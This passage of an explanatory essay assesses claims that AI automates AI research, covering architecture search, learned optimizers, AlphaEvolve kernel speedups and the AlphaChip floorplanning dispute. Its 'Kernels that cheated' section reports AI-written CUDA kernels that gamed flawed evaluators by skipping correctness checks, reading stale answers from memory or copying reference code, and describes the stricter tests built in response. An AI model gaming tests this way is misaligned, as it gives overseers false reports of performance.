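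Plain hyperparameter tuning has done at least as well as architecture search. When researchers used ASHA to tune the settings of a human-designed model for the Penn Treebank, its perplexity fell from 57.3 to 56.3, the same figure published for ENAS. Tuning is also the part of AutoML that is most clearly still used to train language models. The leading companies presumably run larger sweeps than Hugging Face did. Architecture search in the style of 2016 is much less visible. People designed the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and companies publish little about how they modify it.

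### An "AlphaGo moment"

In July 2025, Xu, Liu and colleagues revived the idea with language models in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. They originally titled the paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that beat the world's best Go players, and called their system, ASI-Arch, "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". Some readers objected that ASI-Arch was a narrow architecture search tool. The current version of the paper has a plainer title and abstract.

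ASI-Arch searches for better versions of DeltaNet, a human-designed model that uses linear attention. In a standard Transformer, the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length, while with linear attention it grows only in proportion to the length. A language model reads the results of earlier experiments and some notes from the research literature, then proposes a change to DeltaNet and writes the code. Other agents train the new model, fix errors and analyse the results. The language model can write any code that keeps computation low and fits into the existing software, rather than choosing from a fixed menu of operations, so the search space is much wider than NASNet's. The score that guides the search is one-third training loss, one-third benchmark results and one-third another language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

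The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art, then trained the top five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what Zoph and Le used. The best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on average over 14 benchmarks, compared with 0.34 points higher for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

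This result is weaker than it sounds. Eight of the 14 benchmarks had also guided the search. On those eight, the best design gained 1.52 points over DeltaNet, but on the six new ones it gained only 0.25. Chance may also account for some of the difference. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than the original in the same comparison, with a loss of more than six points on a single benchmark. The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Since every model trained on the same 15 billion tokens, the new designs got more computing time.

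Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with another system, OpenEvolve, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%, and ASI-Arch's best designs were better. But OpenEvolve also builds on its earlier results, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning from earlier experiments helps. The obvious control would be to ask the language model for 1,773 separate proposals, without showing it any results, and keep the best.

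There are hints that this control would do quite well. Three-quarters of the first-round designs beat the baseline, much as nearly every random design in the DARTS space was good. Xu and colleagues also stress that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, which they take as a sign that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. But independent guesses with a fixed chance of success would also produce a straight line. If the system were getting better at research, the line should bend upwards.

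Human knowledge had a large role here too. The notes came from about 100 human-written papers on linear attention. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace where the ideas in each design came from, and it attributed 52% to the notes, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original thinking. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original thinking was under 7%. In a later test, an AI system compiled the notes instead and the search did just as well, so people no longer need to prepare them.

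*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, and again reports an architecture whose gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that language models tend to propose a narrow range of designs familiar from their training data. Their system therefore lets a conventional algorithm choose the general direction and leaves only the details to the language model.

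*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) may be the most convincing successor. Its search evaluated only 63 candidates, so its winner is less likely to be due to luck than one chosen from 1,773. The chosen design gives the model a second, simpler memory for information that is useful to every query. This memory learns first, and the main memory then corrects the remaining error. The design beat three existing ones, including some newer than those ASI-Arch was compared with, and remained effective at 1.3 billion parameters.

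### The random-search test

Anyone who claims that a machine designed something better should also report how well random search does in the same search space, with the same compute and training recipe. Both methods need several runs with different seeds. A comparison with a well-tuned human design is still necessary to show whether the result is useful, but it can't separate the search method's contribution from those of the search space and the training recipe.

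The test works for language models too. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues applied it to nine problems on which Google DeepMind had demonstrated AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly improves programs written by a language model. Sampling programs at random from a language model matched AlphaEvolve on two of the nine problems, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on eight. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that some of the credit belongs to the people who formulated the problems so that they were easy to search.

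Li and Talwalkar propose expressing the result as a "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much compute random search would need to do equally well. A multiple of 10 means that the search strategy saves 90% of the compute, while a multiple close to 1 means that it adds almost nothing, however good the final design is.

The rest of the credit goes to whoever made the space and the recipe, which no longer has to be a person. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the space around it, and a conventional algorithm then searches that space. To measure the language model's contribution, one would run the same algorithm in a space that people made. For DARTS, where people made both the space and the recipe, an accurate claim would be that the search achieved an error rate of 2.78%, compared with 2.92% for random search using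 about the same amount of compute.

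## Testing an automation claim: learned optimizers and machine-written training code

Researchers have also used machines to design optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, and to write training code. An improvement to either can shorten almost every training run, including small experiments. But people often measure these improvements against a badly tuned alternative, or quote the speedup of one part of a run as if it applied to the whole run.

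### From a formula to a trained network

At each training step, software computes a gradient, which shows for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − ηg

Here w is the parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. One learning rate has to serve every parameter, which is awkward if some have gradients around 100 and others around 0.01. Adam, a human-designed rule from 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, the rule is:

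m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a gradient stays at 100, m and √v are both 100, so the parameter moves by η. It also moves by η if the gradient stays at 0.01. If the gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. AdamW, the version that most language model developers have used, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay).

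In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the formula with a small neural network that takes the gradient as input and outputs the update. They used it to train another network for 100 steps, then adjusted the optimizer's parameters to reduce the total loss over those steps. They made these adjustments with Adam, so training the learned optimizer still required a human-designed one.

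The learned optimizer beat Adam and three other standard rules, each with a tuned learning rate, at training a tiny network to recognise handwritten digits. It also worked when Andrychowicz and colleagues doubled the width of the network or added a layer. But it failed when they changed the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input.

### VeLO and its reassessment

Training on a wider range of tasks was the obvious remedy. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google trained a learned optimizer on a huge variety of small networks, including image models, language models and other learned optimizers. For each block of parameters, a larger network takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and produces the weights of a tiny network that updates the individual parameters. Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs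 are Google's AI chips).

Metz and colleagues wrote that VeLO "requires no hyperparameter tuning". They tested it on 83 tasks and measured how long Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than 16 times faster on 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a close relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even when NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials. These baselines were strong, but the tasks were a weaker test because they resembled VeLO's training tasks and were small enough to run on one chip in under an hour.

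VeLO did worse on bigger jobs. Metz and colleagues reported that it fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. It also did worse than an untuned standard optimizer on a language model with 8 billion parameters.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) then tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, comparing it with Adam and four other human-designed optimizers, all at default settings. The paper showed that VeLO does have a setting to tune, because the user must tell it in advance how many steps the run will take. VeLO reached the training target in time on an ad-click prediction task only when told 75% of the true number, while on a task about molecules it had to be told the full number.

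Within the time limit, Adam reached the training target on all four tasks, while VeLO, given the full number of steps, reached it on one. But on data held back from training, VeLO reached three of the four targets, Adam reached one, and no other human-designed optimizer reached more than two. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO fits the training data less closely, which helps on tasks where a close fit worsens results on new data. Their conclusion that VeLO isn't faster is right about training loss, which VeLO was trained to reduce, but a bit too negative for users who care about new data.

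VeLO's savings also have to make up for the compute used to train it. If VeLO halved the compute for every run, its users would break even only after using it on runs that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months. A company like Google might reach that total, but most of the savings would have to come from the largest runs, where VeLO did worst.

### Lion, a rule found by program search

A search can also produce a formula that people can read. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and used an evolutionary search to modify it. At each step, the search copied a promising program and inserted, deleted or altered one line, drawing on 45 mathematical functions. It then trained a small model with the new program and kept the program for further changes. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of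 the compute used to train VeLO, ignoring differences between chips.

The programs that did best on small models often did worse on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues retested the candidates on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. The chosen program still contained some odd steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. The team removed those that made no difference and simplified the rest. The resulting optimizer, Lion, has the following rule, where λ sets the weight decay:

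w ← w − η[sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw]

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

By default, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every parameter moves by the same amount. Lion stores one running average per parameter where Adam stores two, which saves memory. Lion resembles signSGD, an older human-designed rule, but updates its average differently.

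Chen and colleagues ran better controls than most of the architecture searches had. They gave two alternatives four times as much compute as their own search. Random search did much worse, and tuning only the constants in AdamW also did worse. So their search found something that tuning alone would have missed, at least on the small tasks where it was run.

They reported that Lion cut the compute for pretraining image models by a factor of up to five and for language models by up to two. But in their largest language experiments, on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, they saw no difference in perplexity from the standard optimizer, although the models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on benchmarks. Google nevertheless used Lion in production, for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

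*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, this time combined with parts of Adam. The search used runs of only 500 steps, so it is still unclear whether the rule works in long runs.

### When the baseline gets the same tuning

According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), progress on training algorithms had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. The paper introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a fixed target on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which had 18 entries and eight tasks. Under one set of rules, each entrant supplied a range of settings for all tasks, and the organisers tried five combinations from it.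 Under the other, entries got no outside tuning, and any tuning during the run counted towards the time.

Distributed Shampoo, a human-designed optimizer, won under the first set of rules, training about 28% faster on average than a NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW, also human-designed, won under the second set, which fits the original claim made for VeLO. It was the only entry under those rules to beat the baseline, training about 8% faster. VeLO was not among the entrants.

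Shampoo belongs to a family of optimizers that treat a layer's parameters as a matrix, whereas Adam and Lion handle each parameter separately. Muon, which people designed in 2024, is the best-known recent member. It averages the gradients as usual, then applies a short series of matrix multiplications that gives the update about the same strength in every direction. Lion's sign function does roughly the same for individual parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that Muon trains language models twice as fast as AdamW.

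Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned AdamW and ten competing optimizers in the same way, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and predicted the best settings for the largest models from those of the smaller ones. To measure speedup, they divided the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the number the other optimizer needed.

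Much of the claimed advantage came from bad settings for AdamW. Many papers had copied a learning rate from GPT-3, and for a small model, tuning it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Comparing Lion and AdamW with the same settings is also unfair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Comparisons partway through a run can mislead too, since the optimizers' ranking often changes as the learning rate falls towards the end.

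| Optimizer | Designed by | Claimed speedup over Adam or AdamW | Result of retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Training a network | Over 4× on half of 83 tasks | Met 1 of 4 training targets (Adam met 4) and 3 of 4 validation targets (Adam met 1) |
| Lion | Program search, then people | Up to 2× on language models | Up to 5% slower, sometimes slightly faster |
| Sophia | People | 2× | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |
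| Muon | People | 2× | About 1.3× at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

No optimizer in the study by Wen and colleagues was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. They extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters and a standard amount of data. That seems too pessimistic for Muon in general, because the makers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a variant of it. Rankings also depend on the setup. A similar study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two other optimizers, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to that study's smaller batches of training data.

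Human-designed optimizers lost most of their claimed advantage too, so these retests don't show that machines are especially bad at designing optimizers. But Lion is the only one of the eleven that came from an automated search, and its disadvantage relative to AdamW grew with model size.

### A 23% speedup that saves 1%

Gains in code are more reliable, because anyone can time the code. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an AI chip. Experts write the important ones by hand and spend weeks making them fast. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Gideoni and colleagues compared with random sampling, automates part of this work. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that people supply instructions, some working code and an evaluator that scores each new version.

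Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. This made an important kernel 23% faster than with the method Google's experts had designed, and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%.

Both figures are right, because this kernel accounts for only a small share of the training time. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, of which the kernel takes 5.3. Making the kernel 23% faster cuts its time to 5.3 ÷ 1.23 = 4.3 hours, which saves one hour, or 1% of the run. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 5.3 hours, a limit described by Amdahl's law. A 1% saving is still worth having on a run of Gemini's size. On SmolLM3's much smaller final run, it would have been about 2,800 GPU-hours, enough for nine or ten of the team's tests of document masking.

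Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. People still decided where to apply it. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that the team looks for "critical pieces that can be accelerated" with a large impact.

People may still have considerable work to do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity. One large job generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. In a typical project, the researchers built the test environment and did a small run. They then worked out why the results were worse on held-out data, started a larger run and fixed whatever slowed it down. As with Zoph and Le's search, the number of designs is a poor guide to the human hours saved.

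### Kernels that cheated

The evaluator can also be wrong. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. It had improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, but the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that an outside user soon found that some of the kernels were bogus. These kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct answers. Sakana AI admitted the flaw and apologised, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

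Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass such a test without doing any work. The test reads the answer from a particular region of memory. If the correct answer from an earlier calculation is still there, a kernel that does nothing appears correct and extremely fast. In other cases, the model writes a kernel but calls an existing library instead of using it.

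*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is Sakana AI's follow-up. On 200 of the tasks, a revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when the team removed the flawed tasks. Some tasks, for example, contained calculations that didn't affect the answer, so a kernel could skip them. Such loopholes produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Lange and colleagues built a stricter test that varies the inputs and starting values and covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. On this test, the best kernels ran the forward pass up to 2.5 times as fast as plain PyTorch, the standard training software, but gained less in the backward pass. Plain PyTorch is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because compilers and specialist libraries can often do better.

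Stricter checks have since become normal. *Kevin* (2025) trained a language model specifically to write kernels, raising the share that were correct from 56% to 82%. The model sometimes copied the reference code instead of writing a kernel, so the team added rules to catch this. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison. For each task, its reviewers rejected the fastest kernel if it cheated or merely called PyTorch, then moved on to the next fastest.

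By late 2026, many groups were using language models to write kernels. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites at least seven other projects from 2025 and 2026, including work by Nvidia and the PyTorch team. Companies also use such systems in production. Kohli, of Google DeepMind, writes that AlphaEvolve is making Google's infrastructure more efficient and helping customers improve their machine learning models. According to a summary on daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of a transformer. This figure is more useful than a kernel speedup because it covers the training of a whole model, but how much it shows depends on how well Klarna's engineers had already optimised the code.

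### Equal tuning and whole-system gains

Anyone who claims that AI found a faster method should tune the old method equally hard. AlgoPerf does this by giving every optimizer the same small number of trials, which shows what a user with little time would get. Wen and colleagues instead tune each optimizer until further tuning stops helping, which is closer to what a large laboratory would do before an expensive run. Anyone making a claim about frontier training should tune the second way, at several model sizes, and compare the models at the end of training. For a kernel, equal tuning means giving the agent the same budget to improve the best existing library or compiler settings as it had for the new kernel, and checking both results with the same tests.

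The publisher should also report the gain for the whole system, after subtracting any overhead. Wen and colleagues measure speedup in tokens, which leaves out the extra computation Muon needs at each step. A 1.1-times speedup in tokens would save 9% of training time if steps took no longer, but only about 4.5% if each step took 5% longer. A kernel's share of the run affects the gain more than its speedup does. If an operation takes 1% of a run, making it 100 times faster saves 0.99% of the run. AlphaEvolve saved about as much by making a larger part of Gemini's training 23% faster.

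Labour savings also need to be scaled by the task's share of the team's hours. If kernel work used to take up 5% of those hours, automating 90% of it frees 4.5% of the team's time, minus the hours people now spend writing evaluators and looking for kernels that exploit flaws in them.

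## Testing an automation claim: chip floorplans

AI also helps design the chips it runs on, work that Toner and colleagues count as part of AI R&D. In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a program had learned to lay out parts of the company's AI chips at least as well as human experts. Outsiders could recheck the architecture searches and optimizers because those ran on public data. But Google's chip designs are secret, and five years later researchers still disagree about how good the program is.

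### Where to put the memory

A chip contains millions of standard cells, tiny circuits that each do one simple operation, and far fewer macros, large ready-made components that are mostly memory. Floorplanning here means deciding where the macros go. Engineers divide a big chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. According to *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022), there are typically fewer than 1,000 macros to place.

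If two macros that exchange data are far apart, the wires between them are long, so signals use more power and may arrive late. If macros are packed too tightly, there is no room for the wires, which engineers call congestion. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng et al., 2023) notes that macro placement is NP-hard, meaning no known method can reliably find the best layout in a reasonable time.

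To find out how good a floorplan is, engineers have to run software that places the standard cells and routes the wires, then measure wire length, power and timing. That is too slow to repeat for every trial layout, so an automated search needs a quicker estimate.

### How AlphaChip works

Google's program, now called AlphaChip, learns by reinforcement learning, as Zoph and Le's controller did. It works on one block at a time:

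1. Software divides the block into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters.
2. A neural network takes in the state, which consists of the netlist (a list of the components and their connections), the positions of the macros placed so far, and the macro that comes next.
3. The network picks a grid cell, and the program puts the macro at its centre. This repeats until every macro has a place.
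4. A conventional algorithm positions the clusters of standard cells around the macros.
5. The program calculates a proxy cost, a cheap stand-in for the final measurements. The reward is minus this cost.

With the weights that Cheng and colleagues used, the formula is:

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

All three quantities are normalised. For Ariane, a small open-source processor, Google published a run with a wire length of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868, which gives a proxy cost of about 0.79.

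The network first trains on other blocks. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early version of the *Nature* paper, presents this pre-training as the method's main advantage, because the program gets faster and better as it sees more chips. For the main results in *Nature*, Google's researchers pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from the company's TPUs. On Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.

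The *Nature* paper compared the results with human layouts and two older automatic methods. It concluded that the program took under six hours to produce floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

### The dispute

Some of the first objections came from a group of Google researchers, who argued in a draft called *Stronger Baselines* that simulated annealing, one of the older methods in the comparison, does better than AlphaChip if properly implemented. Simulated annealing, which dates from 1983, makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and keeps those that improve it. Early on it also keeps some that make the layout worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a layout that no single change would improve.

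In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), three of the *Nature* paper's authors, write that a Google committee declined to publish the draft in 2022 because the experiments did not support its conclusions. They also gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the draft's version of annealing. Outsiders can't check either side, because the draft relied on Google's internal code and they know the committee's view only from a court filing. One Google employee suspected fraud but, according to another filing that Goldie and colleagues quote, said he had no evidence.

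Google released most of AlphaChip's code in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rewrote two parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs, and presented a replication at a conference in 2023. They trained AlphaChip from scratch on open designs and found that annealing and human experts generally did better.

Later that year the chip researcher Igor Markov posted a critique based on the *Nature* paper, the internal draft and the San Diego replication. *Communications of the ACM* published it in November 2024. Markov accused the *Nature* paper of cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. Goldie and colleagues deny these accusations and object that he offered no new data. They add that he did not disclose that he had co-written the internal draft or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing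 software. Goldie and colleagues also have an interest, since they are defending their own work, as does Kahng, who helped to develop RePlAce, the other older method in the *Nature* comparison.

*Nature* opened an investigation and a second round of peer review in September 2023. A year later it published an addendum that clarified the methods and upheld the paper. An editor had told the authors there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal's decision does not settle whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives.

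### What the rerun found

More usefully, *That Chip Has Sailed* lists technical objections to the San Diego replication. Cheng and colleagues addressed most of them in a much larger study completed in late 2025. In the table, "collectors" are parallel processes that generate trial layouts for the network to learn from.

| Objection | 2023 replication | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also used Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
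| Too little compute | 26 collectors, 8 GPUs | 256 collectors, 8 GPUs (*Nature*: 512 and 16) |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds of training | 400 rounds, twice what Google suggests |
| Chips too old | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added 7 nanometres, including Google's own public test design |

The San Diego team still used less compute than Google, but probably enough. On Google's version of Ariane, they got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published run, so they seem to have run the program correctly.

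The tests used three open chip designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324). Each came in three manufacturing technologies, making nine cases. The competing layouts came from simulated annealing, from RePlAce, from a commercial Cadence tool, and from experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego. The same Cadence software then routed every layout and took the final measurements.

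Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip, Google's method, had the lowest in the other three, all on MemPool Group, the largest design. After routing, AlphaChip had better overall timing than annealing in six cases but longer wires in seven. The Cadence tool had the shortest wires in eight. On the two larger designs, the human layouts beat AlphaChip's in five of six cases. The results for BlackParrot at 45 nanometres show how much the ranking of methods depends on the measure.

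| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.6 |
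| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | (under 12 hours' work) |

Lower is better in every column. Total lateness is the summed time by which signals miss their deadlines, and CPU-hours count each GPU as ten CPUs.

The human layout has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, while annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst timing. Across 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for Ariane at 7 nanometres, Cheng and colleagues found that proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding from the 2023 replication by noting that language models also train on a rough proxy, predicting the next word. That is a reasonable defence of the training method, but a claim to beat human experts has to rest on the final measurements.

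Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters, at least on large designs. Pre-training cut AlphaChip's wire length on BlackParrot by 31%. On a 532-macro design that the San Diego team made by copying Ariane four times, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network succeeded. Annealing still did better than the pre-trained network on that design. It needed 12% less wire, by an estimate made before routing, and took 10 hours instead of 189. The Cadence tool did even better in about five minutes. These running times aren't a fair test of the six-hour claim, because the team used half as many collectors as Google and trained for longer than Google suggests.

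Another objection was that the commercial software came out years after AlphaChip and might have borrowed from it. So Cheng and colleagues tried a 2019 version of the Cadence tool on Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, with somewhat worse timing. They also dropped a criticism from 2023, when they had found that AlphaChip benefited from a rough initial layout made by other software. In the new tests the initial layout made little difference, as Goldie and colleagues had maintained.

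The open evidence is fairly clear that the version Google released works and sometimes beats the alternatives, but that on these designs it isn't generally better than experts or good conventional software, and that it needs far more computing.

### Evidence from Google's own chips

Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer in charge of each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements rather than the proxy, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also came first more often than the human experts. The study was well designed, but the blocks are secret, and Goldie and colleagues say the software licences forbid public comparisons, so outsiders cannot repeat the study or learn which tools lost.

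Google has also used the layouts. By the same account, it sent 10 to manufacture in the TPU v5e in 2020, 15 in the v5p in 2021 and 25 in Trillium in 2022, and adopted 7 for its Axion processors in 2024. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* credits AlphaChip with superior layouts for three TPU generations, and InfoQ (2025) repeated Google's description of them as "superhuman". Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research. That seems unlikely, given what TPUs are worth to the company, and Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the program. Use in production is good evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but weaker evidence that they beat the best alternative. The counts would be more informative if Google also said how many blocks each chip has.

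Both sides could be right about the chips they tested. New TPU blocks probably resemble the older ones AlphaChip was trained on, while BlackParrot and MemPool Group do not. Google may also have better versions of the program than the one it released. Only tests on Google's designs could show whether either explanation is correct.

### OpenAI's models and AMD's GPU

More recent claims concern language models and cover much more of chip design than floorplanning. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and improved open-source-style processor cores built on the public RISC-V standard. It had also worked with the chip company AMD. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) says this work "allegedly" packed a year of chip development into less than five months.

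PPA stands for power, performance and area, so a single percentage combines three quantities. If the score is performance divided by the product of power and area, for example, a chip that is 5% faster, uses 4% less power and is 4% smaller scores 14% better. A buyer who cares mainly about speed would notice only the 5%. It also matters whether a gain applies to the whole GPU or only to the circuits that the models worked on. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain applied to only one kernel. The time saving implies that development was at least 2.4 times as fast, but that figure depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the GPU is unreleased.

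OpenAI's Jalapeño chip raises the same problem. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the manufacturer, in nine months. This was OpenAI's first chip, so the company has no earlier project of its own to compare with. OpenAI measured the chip's speed with a public benchmark and public models, so the speed is easier to check than AI's contribution.

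### A small part of chip design

Before laying out a chip, engineers choose its architecture, describe its logic in code and check that the logic is correct. Software then turns the code into a netlist. Floorplanning comes next, followed by the power supply, the standard cells, the clock, the wiring and more checks. *Revolution or Hype?* (2025) concludes that earlier AI tools for single steps such as placement brought measurable gains but had limited impact on the overall design cycle.

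There seems to be no reliable figure for floorplanning's share of the work, but we can make a rough estimate of the hours saved. The experts in the San Diego study took less than 12 hours per design. If each of Trillium's 25 AlphaChip layouts had replaced 12 hours of work, the saving would be 300 hours, or about two months for one engineer. TPU blocks may well take longer, because engineers revise them as the rest of the chip changes. Even at ten times as long, the saving would be only about a year and a half of one person's time, on what Goldie and colleagues call a multi-billion-dollar project. A better floorplan may be worth much more than the labour it saves, since it can reduce the power use of every chip made from it, but that gain in quality should be counted separately from the share of work automated.

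### The outside-rerun test

Anyone who claims that AI designs chips better than people or existing software should let an outsider rerun the comparison on open designs, against current commercial tools. The outsider needs the code, any pre-trained weights, the exact input files and permission from the software companies to publish the results. They should compare the methods on final measurements after routing, and run each method several times, because AlphaChip's training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same machine with the same random seed.

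The San Diego team did not fully meet this standard at first. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 45-nanometre results but did not receive them, and the 12-nanometre technology is still proprietary. The updated study comes much closer because Cheng and colleagues have published their data and, with Cadence's permission, the scripts that run its software. Repeating the full evaluation still requires a Cadence licence. Other researchers have independently reproduced the team's annealing results.

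Open designs can't fully represent the newest commercial chips, so a company may reasonably reply that its method works better on its own chips. Google could test that reply by releasing a few blocks from a retired TPU, along with AlphaChip's layouts and those by Google's engineers. OpenAI could most easily start with the RISC-V cores, because outsiders can compare an improved core with the original without seeing any of AMD's secrets.

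## What benchmarks of machine learning engineering and research show

Zoph and Le's controller chose filter sizes from a list of options, and AlphaChip placed macros on a grid. An agent can work on a whole problem, including deciding what to try next. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well agents do this. Scores have risen fast, and several well-known tests are now too easy for the best models. But agents did much worse in October 2026, when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

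### Old Kaggle competitions

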